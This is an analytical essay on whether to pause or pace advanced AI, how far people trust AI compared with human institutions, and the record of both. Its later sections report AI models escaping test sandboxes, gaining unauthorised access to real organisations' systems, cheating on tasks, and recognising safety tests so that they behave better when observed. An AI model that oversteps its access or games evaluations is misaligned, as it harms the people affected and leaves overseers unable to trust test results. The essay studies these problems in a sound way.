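So far the planner has known the risk. In Bostrom's last model, the planner starts by treating risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The planner chooses a policy rather than a date, and plans to launch soon if the tests keep going well and continue safety work if they don't.

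In the scenario above, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years if the true risk began at 1 percent and 8.9 years if it began at 99 percent. Compared with no testing, the average launch comes about 14 months later and the average risk at launch falls from 23 to 21 percent. In another scenario, tests bring the launch forward by two years and slightly raise the average risk, because good results make the planner willing to go sooner. Testing increases expected value in every scenario, but by less than 4 percent.

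Those gains are small partly because Bostrom assumed infrequent and fairly insensitive tests. Better tests would be worth more. He also stresses that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A company that has promised investors a release date may be unwilling to change its plans.

### Is anyone able to wait?

All of these models assume that somebody controls the date. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, were worried that nobody does. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to use them yet.

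Amodei, who also signed, went further in September, arguing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could extend that period substantially.

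In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimates that such a rule, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Even a 5-month delay is well under the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for and the 1.3 years in Bostrom's scenario.

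Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland calls it useful practice, and expects it to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic keeps it up. Häggström (2026) is far less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is unkind, but it identifies a real weakness. Slowing down helps only if the risks become clearer or developers can see them early enough to stop, and a delay with no plan for learning anything mainly postpones the harm.

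A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill therefore combines refusing superintelligence with waiting on less advanced AI.

### If we wait, won't someone else go ahead?

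Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Companies make a similar argument about their competitors.

The timing rule can take account of rivals. Suppose that there is a yearly chance *h* that a rival launches first, and that the rival's system has a probability *Q* of causing a catastrophe. Waiting then costs an extra *h*(*Q* − *P*) a year, and the risk at which it is best to launch becomes

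*P* = (*m* + *hQ*)/(*k* + *m* + *h*).

The table uses the earlier figures for an existing person (a 2.5 percent hazard and a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year) and adds a 20 percent chance each year that a rival launches.

| Risk from the rival's system | Best wait |
|---|---|
| The same as one's own at that time | 7.5 years |
| 60% | 2 years |
| 100% | none |

The prospect of a rival going ahead is a reason to launch first only if the rival is more dangerous, either because it is careless or because its control of a working system would itself be a disaster. If the rival's system would be as safe as one's own, the rival might still cut the wait short, but racing to launch first would only mean launching at a higher risk. The case for launching first also assumes that a successful launch would stop the rival from launching later.

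A company that races can also speed up its rivals. Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt Anthropic's good practices, and he thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can also set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits, and that Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right about those standards, spreading them does little to make up for a faster race.

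Lifland agrees that the United States can't wait alone for as long as necessary. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. But he reaches the opposite conclusion from Amodei. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

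There is little evidence about whether such a deal is possible. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. But Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start. Lifland's plan has the advantage of testing whether a deal is possible instead of guessing that it isn't.

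### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or to secret military programmes if the pause exempts national security. A pause that came too early could achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. To enforce a pause, governments could also build a powerful surveillance system and keep it afterwards.

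Two of his dangers are directly relevant to the timing models. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while companies were barred from training larger models. When the pause ended, developers could use all that progress at once, and AI might advance faster and more dangerously than if nobody had paused. The risk in the rule would then fall more slowly than expected, or even rise. A pause that covered chips and algorithm research would avoid this but be harder to enforce.

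The other danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent, which would destroy the option that waiting is supposed to preserve. Bostrom thinks this danger is greatest under a strictly enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere. It is smallest when a leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, since that pause ends as soon as a competitor catches up. He puts present leads at only a few months, so this kind of pause would also be the shortest.

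Most of the dangers on the list concern how people carry out a pause. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy. The list gives people who want to wait good reason to prefer some plans over others, but it can't show that going ahead is safer without an estimate of how likely these dangers are.

### What evidence would make waiting worthwhile?

The timing rule implies a minimum speed for safety work. Waiting pays only if the risk falls faster than *m*(1 − *P*)/*P* a year.

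| Present risk | Fall needed at a hazard of 2.5% | At 0.8% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% a year | 15% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 6% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The first two hazards are to people now alive, and the last is to humanity as a whole. On an impersonal view, almost any real progress on safety justifies waiting. For existing people, whether to wait depends on how dangerous a launch would be now and how quickly safety work could reduce that danger. If the risk is 30 percent, even quite slow progress justifies waiting, but if it is 5 percent, progress would have to be very fast.

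Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about this speed. Amodei believes that a year or two of work on current models could achieve a great deal. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence in that time, even with help from AI systems. Nobody has a way to measure whether the risk of catastrophe is falling from one year to the next, so both could be describing their own hopes and fears.

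It would help if researchers published a safety method, predicted that it would work on the next, more capable generation of models, and then reported whether it did. Repeated success would suggest that safety work is keeping up, while repeated failure would suggest that the risk is not falling at all. Independent teams could also hide a dangerous goal in a model and see how often other teams find it, which would give some idea of how many unsafe systems a test misses. In the example with the invented scores, a test that catches half of the unsafe systems raises the chance of a good outcome needed to justify an immediate launch to 60 percent, and a perfect test raises it to 75 percent. A test that a system can recognise and pass on purpose provides no useful evidence, and it does harm if people trust it.

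Someone also has to understand the results. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that time pressure reduces scrutiny, and that safety documents written with AI can look coherent even when no person understands their argument. It proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions and challenge it, and that they record what they don't understand. It also says that high-stakes decisions, such as those in aviation, require far more evidence than everyday ones. A decision about superintelligence would need at least as much evidence as one in aviation, and 60 to 90 days is a very short time to gather it.

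Lifland doubts that companies or governments can yet base the pace of development on safety evidence, because judgements about risk are so contested. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is simpler to define and could work sooner, but it provides no criterion for lifting it. People who want to wait for evidence need to say which results would lead them to launch and set a deadline for deciding whether safety work is making progress. If it isn't, they have no reason to keep waiting and must again choose between going ahead and halting.

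## What does it mean to trust AI more than human institutions?

People who have given up on waiting must choose between going ahead with advanced AI and halting it, and many will choose based on whom they trust. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks many young Americans see existing institutions as so broken that putting AI in charge could hardly make things worse. He considers this reasoning "incredibly dangerous", according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. Distrusting institutions is not a reason to trust AI, and it isn't obvious what trusting an AI system would involve.

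### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Parents who trust a babysitter, for example, give the babysitter power over their child and some freedom to decide how to use it.

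In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin bases trust on interests rather than on goodwill, as Baier does. He describes trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you if I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. On this account, a customer has more reason to trust a local mechanic who needs repeat business than a garage beside a distant motorway.

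Hardin doubted that citizens can trust governments in this sense, since they know too little about what motivates officials, and he thought liberal government doesn't require such trust. David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to assume that every man is a knave, and elections, courts and a free press limit what knaves can do. The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026) reports that only 37 percent of people in OECD countries have high or moderately high trust in their parliament. That may be a bad sign, but it doesn't show that parliaments work badly, because they are supposed to work even when voters are suspicious.

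The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy. She objects to the common aim of increasing trust, because trusting a swindler more would be disastrous. She thinks people should look for evidence of competence, honesty and reliability, and be clear about what they are trusting someone to do. In a 2013 talk, she said she might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

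These accounts have different implications for AI. For Baier, people can trust an AI system only if it is capable of goodwill or ill will towards them. Otherwise, they merely rely on it, although they may trust the company behind it, which could betray them.

On Hardin's account, whether the company is trustworthy depends on its interests. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to serve its customers well, because it wants them to return, but flattery might bring them back as effectively as the truth. The problem is worse for a superintelligence, which would have more power than the company. If it needed nothing from people, it would lack the local mechanic's reason to respect their interests, and its conduct would depend on whatever goals its training had produced.

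O'Neill's approach is the easiest to apply because we don't have to settle whether an AI system has interests or a will. We can ask whether there is good evidence that a system is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task, and ask the same about a ministry or a court.

### What people say they trust

The best-known evidence that people trust AI more than institutions comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, which held seven rounds of online dialogues with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

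Other reports give the same number a different meaning. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58 percent of about 1,050 participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) repeats this version and calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges". This second version seems closer to what the Collective Intelligence Project asked, since the questions in its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* are about how much people trust each party, not which they trust more.

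The two versions are not equivalent. The published totals imply that between 30 and 58 percent of people trust their chatbot but not officials. The share is 30 percent if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, and 58 percent if nobody trusts both. When the project asked people directly whether AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives, 37 percent agreed.

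The project also found that 55 percent of people trust chatbots but only about 34 percent trust AI companies. The wording could explain part of this gap, since the project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether companies "do what is right". A person can think that a bank serves its customers well but does wrong to everyone else. Still, the gap is large, and Agnew, the project's research director, reports a similar gap in distrust, with 15.5 percent of people distrusting chatbots and 36.9 percent distrusting the companies.

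Family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots in these surveys. So even the evidence AI's supporters like best doesn't show that people trust AI more than human institutions in general. The samples are also small, at about 15 people per country in each round.

American polls from 2026 are much less favourable to AI. In June, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center). CNBC polled 1,088 people on whether they trusted nine leaders of the industry to act responsibly. Most respondents distrusted each leader, with distrust ranging from 65 percent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 percent for Alex Karp of Palantir (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*).

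In July, researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent had used a major AI tool. Yet fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, about half thought AI should play no part.

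The Rutgers survey also illustrates O'Neill's point that people's trust in something may not match how trustworthy it is. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Both groups had access to the same AI systems, so changes in the systems can't fully explain these shifts. Daily users were far more likely than others to say that they understood the basics of AI, but they correctly judged only 49 percent of a set of statements about it, which is close to the 48 percent for all respondents and about what guessing would produce.

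One poll points the other way. In autumn 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute polled 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. Giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions was supported by 41 percent and opposed by 49 percent. That is high support for so radical a proposal. But the question, as The Washington Times (2025) quotes it, begins "If AI continues to improve", so respondents were comparing a better AI with the lawmakers they have now. Young adults have also become warier of AI since then. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 percent in a year.

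### Trusting an answer and trusting a ruler

These polls conflict less than they seem to because they cover different tasks. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to compare AI with professionals in various jobs, now and a decade from now.

| Task | AI better now | AI worse now | AI better in ten years | AI worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
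| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Writing legislation | 12% | 47% | 17% | 44% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% | 52% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% | 56% |

The pattern makes sense, even though the respondents may be wrong about what AI can do, especially in ten years. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax rule can check the answer, ask another chatbot or ignore it. They chose that chatbot, and a wrong answer mostly harms them.

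A governing AI would make decisions for everyone, including people who never agreed to it, and nobody could ignore them. To trust it, people would have to believe that it would keep acting well when nobody could overrule it. Good tax advice from a chatbot is hardly evidence of that, because the user has the final say.

Better performance might not be enough to change people's minds. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. This preference could be prejudice, and if human involvement made the readings worse, more patients would die. It could also be a reasonable wish for someone who can notice an unusual case and take responsibility for the result.

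### Unfair comparisons

A fair comparison between AI and human institutions uses the AI systems that companies would probably build and the institutions that would probably exist at the time. An easy mistake is to compare actual politicians with an ideal AI that is impartial, tireless and impossible to bribe. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz called this kind of comparison the "nirvana" approach and complained that his colleagues used it to compare real markets with ideal governments. Supporters of a halt can make the same mistake in reverse, by comparing the worst AI they can imagine with a government that listens to experts and keeps its promises.

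Another mistake is to treat a current chatbot's behavior, good or bad, as evidence about a future superintelligence, because the two could differ in their abilities, goals and power. For example, a chatbot that invents a court case doesn't show that a superintelligence would be a bad judge.

People also confuse trusting AI more with trusting it enough. A survey reported in *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*, from the American trade publication Government Technology, found that 37 percent of respondents trust AI searches to provide reliable information, while 31 percent trust information from the US government. Neither source had the trust of a majority, so the best available option may still not be an acceptable one.

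Companies and states build AI, train it and give it instructions, so the most serious mistake is to treat it as an alternative to human institutions. In 2025 Albania's government appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister. An Albanian who trusts Diella more than human ministers must still trust the people who set it up and decide what it may do.

Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that an AI system will do what its developer intends, but only 40 percent confident that the developer intends what is good for the public. They can be at most 40 percent confident that both are true, however reliable the system is. The system might refuse bad instructions, which would raise the chance of a good result, but whether it refuses depends largely on how the developer trained it.

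Governments are also involved, because they both regulate AI and use it. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it’s AI’s biggest problem* reports that 84 percent of the British public fear the government will put its partnerships with big technology companies ahead of the public interest when it regulates AI. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes a survey that asked people which of six good results they expected from government use of AI, including lower costs, fair treatment and human control of critical decisions. The most common response, from 35 percent, was to expect none of them. People with high trust in government tended to be more optimistic. If trust were simply moving from institutions to machines, we might expect them to be less optimistic, though people could feel differently about an AI that no government controlled.

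### Six criteria for a fair comparison

The accounts of trust suggest what to compare instead. O'Neill looks for evidence of competence, honesty and reliability, which outsiders need some way to check. Hardin's account depends on what the trusted party wants and what it would lose by behaving badly. Baier emphasizes vulnerability, so it is important to know whether people can take back what they have entrusted. None of the three pays much attention to how failures combine, which matters a great deal when copies of one system could work in every office in a country.

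| Criterion | Test question |
|---|---|
| Competence | How well does it do this particular task, including in unusual cases? |
| Aims | What will it pursue when the interests of those who control it conflict with everyone else's? |
| Accountability | Who must explain a bad decision, and what can they lose because of it? |
| Verifiability | Can outsiders check the other answers without taking its word for them? |
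| Independence of failures | If one part goes wrong, will the rest go wrong in the same way? |
| Reversibility | If trust turns out to be misplaced, can people take the power back in time? |

Each question should be about the same task and period for the AI and the institution. "Is AI more competent than government?" has no answer, but "Would this system allocate hospital beds better than the current committee next year?" might have one.

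A competent AI can have bad aims, and the more competent it is, the more dangerous those aims are. It is hard to judge a chatbot's aims from how satisfied its users are. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 44.5 percent of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8 percent felt less certain. The figures would be the same whether the AI gave people good reasons or just tended to agree with them, and an AI that tended to agree would probably earn their trust too.

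An AI system is hard to hold accountable because fines and prison don't punish it in the ordinary sense. Someone else has to answer for its mistakes, such as the company that built it or the official who used it. This can work if the law makes clear who is responsible and that party has enough control to prevent the mistakes. It would fail if the AI became powerful enough to ignore both the law and the responsible party. Human institutions can lack accountability too, since a large committee can make it impossible to tell who was responsible for anything.

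AI is easier to test than human officials. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, and see whether its answer changes, which they can't do with a minister. However, good answers in a test don't show what a system would do with real power, particularly if it can recognise the test. Most people can't carry out such checks anyway. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20 percent of Americans said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

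### Why separate failures matter

Suppose three judges decide a case by majority vote, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Now suppose three copies of one AI model replace the judges, and each copy is wrong only 5 percent of the time. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is also wrong 5 percent of the time. The court then makes nearly twice as many mistakes as it did with the judges, even though each copy makes half as many as a single judge.

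Real judges are not fully independent, because they may share the same training, social class or party. If they decided as if they were one judge in more than about 31 percent of cases, the AI court would make fewer mistakes. The court could also combine different models, but this helps less if the companies trained them on similar data. When the US government announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce many of the figures. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* notes that several chatbots suggested the same formula for dealing with trade deficits. This doesn't prove that officials used a chatbot, but it suggests that a second chatbot does not always give an independent opinion.

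### How much should reversibility count?

Voters can usually replace a bad government after a few years, but they can't reverse a decision to hand power to a system that can't be removed. An irreversible handover could still sometimes be the better choice. If a country's elections produce a bad government half of the time, and an AI that would rule permanently has a 10 percent chance of being bad, then over 50 years citizens could expect, on average, 25 bad years with elections and 5 with the AI.

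Those invented figures favour the AI only if a bad year under it would be less than five times as bad as a bad year under elected leaders. Wanting another term gives elected leaders a reason to limit the damage they do, which a ruler that nobody can remove would lack.

The comparison also depends on the 10 percent, which someone would have to estimate before giving up control. Citizens can start with a guess and correct it if the arrangement is reversible. Otherwise, they need good evidence about the system's aims in advance, and nobody has yet shown how to get it for a system far more capable than the people testing it. The 35 percent of young voters in the Rasmussen survey who would let an advanced AI control the world's largest militaries would be accepting an arrangement that might be impossible to undo. A person could more reasonably let the same AI draft laws, since a parliament could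 amend them.

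## What does the record show about AI systems and about human institutions?

The six criteria for comparing AI with human institutions (competence, aims, accountability, verifiability, independence of failures and reversibility) are useful only with evidence about both. Institutions have long records, including 80 years in charge of nuclear weapons. Most of the evidence about AI dates from 2026 and concerns systems that their owners can still switch off.

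### Competence

Forecasting is a fair test of competence, because governing requires it and nobody can look up the answers. ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction sites, many of them about one-off events.

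The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasting company Good Judgment, objects that this compares improving AI systems with a snapshot of human forecasters from two years ago. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions, so they can do well by copying it. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

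General-purpose models are weaker forecasters than specialised systems. In May 2026 they were still well short of professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *AI forecasting in 2026* also puts the professionals ahead of individual bots. The best specialised systems probably forecast about as well as very skilled people, which would make them better than most officials.

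An adviser also needs to recognise when it doesn't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm that runs it, Artificial Analysis, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. When the test began, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to invent an answer than to give a correct one. By about September 2026, Artificial Analysis had the most accurate model answering 67 percent of the questions correctly. The firm's announcements in October and November gave these rates of guessing:

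| Model | Share of unknown answers on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first gives a wrong answer to 59 percent of the 40 questions it doesn't know, or about 24, and the second to 4 percent, or one or two. A government could reasonably rely on the second model and not the first, although both know the same amount. Ministers also guess when they don't know, but they haven't been given a comparable test.

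Human institutions have achieved things on a much larger scale than any test of AI. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. When the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign against the disease in 1967, there were still at least 10 million cases a year. The last natural case occurred in 1977, after a campaign that cost about $300 million and that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported.

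The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Every country has joined it, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The response to Covid-19 went much worse. WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Scientists and companies produced vaccines within a year of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that these saved between 14 and 20 million lives in their first year. A 2025 analysis by John Ioannidis and colleagues estimates that they saved only 2.5 million lives up to 2024. Distribution was poor,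 since fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

Institutions did best when countries shared a goal, the solution was affordable and progress was easy to measure. That is encouraging for narrow agreements about AI, such as a shared system for reporting incidents, but less so for a permanent halt. Countries disagree about that goal, and they would be giving up something far more valuable than the ozone-depleting propellants they phased out of spray cans.

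### Aims

Developers infer an AI system's aims mainly from what it does, because nobody can read them directly. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's earlier rating of "very low". Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it checked. In these cases the model was trying to complete a user's task, and the company found no sign of an independent goal.

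The rating rose because of incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of that test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

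These systems' behavior did not seem aimed at gaining power for themselves, which is reassuring. But a powerful system that breaks rules to finish its work could still do great harm, just as a civil servant who broke the law only to finish work for a minister would still be unfit for high office.

Later models have behaved better in tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 broke out of its test environment less often. In one deliberately weakened environment, it exceeded its limits in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026). Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less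 likely to cheat on complex tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is often critical of Anthropic but tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

People in institutions often have bad aims. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Self-interest played a large part even in the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest maker of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted, opposed controls for years and began to support international limits in 1986, when it had the prospect of selling substitutes.

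But people understand self-interest and can design elections and audits to account for it. Developers have no comparable understanding of what aims a much more capable AI would have. The low rates of misbehaviour are good evidence of how current models behave in their current jobs, but only weak evidence of what a much more capable successor would aim for.

### Accountability

In November 2025, the UK's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The inquiry provided some accountability, since independent investigators questioned the prime minister who had ordered the lockdown under oath and published their findings. But this took more than five years, and the main decision-makers had left office by then.

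When an AI system does damage, people have to hold its developer or user responsible rather than the system. Anthropic notified the organisations that its models had affected and published accounts of what happened. That is better than silence, but the accounts came from the company's investigation of itself.

The US government has relied heavily on voluntary promises from AI companies. Seven companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed that September (Longterm Wiki fact sheet). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some of these may have good security that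 they don't discuss, so when a company scores low, the public can't tell whether it broke its promise.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" there is simply the administration's name for AI. The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

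| When | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| By the end of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

One purpose of the controls is to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So the government responded within a few months to the kind of incident that had just happened. But the promises are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline in the table without an auditor finding anything out. Open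 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

### Verifiability

AI systems are easier to test than officials, but the results are less informative if a system can recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether its alignment was being tested in 96 percent of cases. In Anthropic's own audit, test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the model's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These figures come from cheema (2026), who complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect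 safety tests*, reports similar findings for Chinese models.

A small, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is consistent with the idea that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Fable 5.2, the general-use version of Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the experimenter added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version.

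Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in a study for OpenAI, where all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made its behaviour much better or much worse, depending on whether the description was correct. The two results may be compatible, because the line in peralice's experiment also revealed what the test was measuring. Either way, evaluators can't correct a test score simply by assuming that the model behaved better during the test and lowering the score to compensate.

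A calculation with invented figures shows how much evidence this could cost. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that a system has good aims. A system with good aims always passes a certain test, and one with bad aims passes half of the time. After a pass, their confidence should rise to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

Now suppose a system with bad aims recognises the test 90 percent of the time and passes whenever it does. It then passes 95 percent of the time overall, and a pass raises confidence only from 80 to about 81 percent. Repeating the test a thousand times might add very little, since the system could recognise it every time.

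Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Outside checks have been limited. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Published scores can also change. OpenAI altered some of its results for the Astra model after launch, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

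Institutions that do well in an assessment can also perform badly in practice. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for pandemic preparedness. Both later recorded more Covid-19 deaths per person than most rich countries.

Checks work better when what matters can be physically measured. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Because the gas could be measured in the air, nobody had to trust factory owners or governments to report it. Tracking chips and electricity use might allow similar checks on how much computing a company does, but no instrument can yet measure an AI system's goals.

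### Independence of failures

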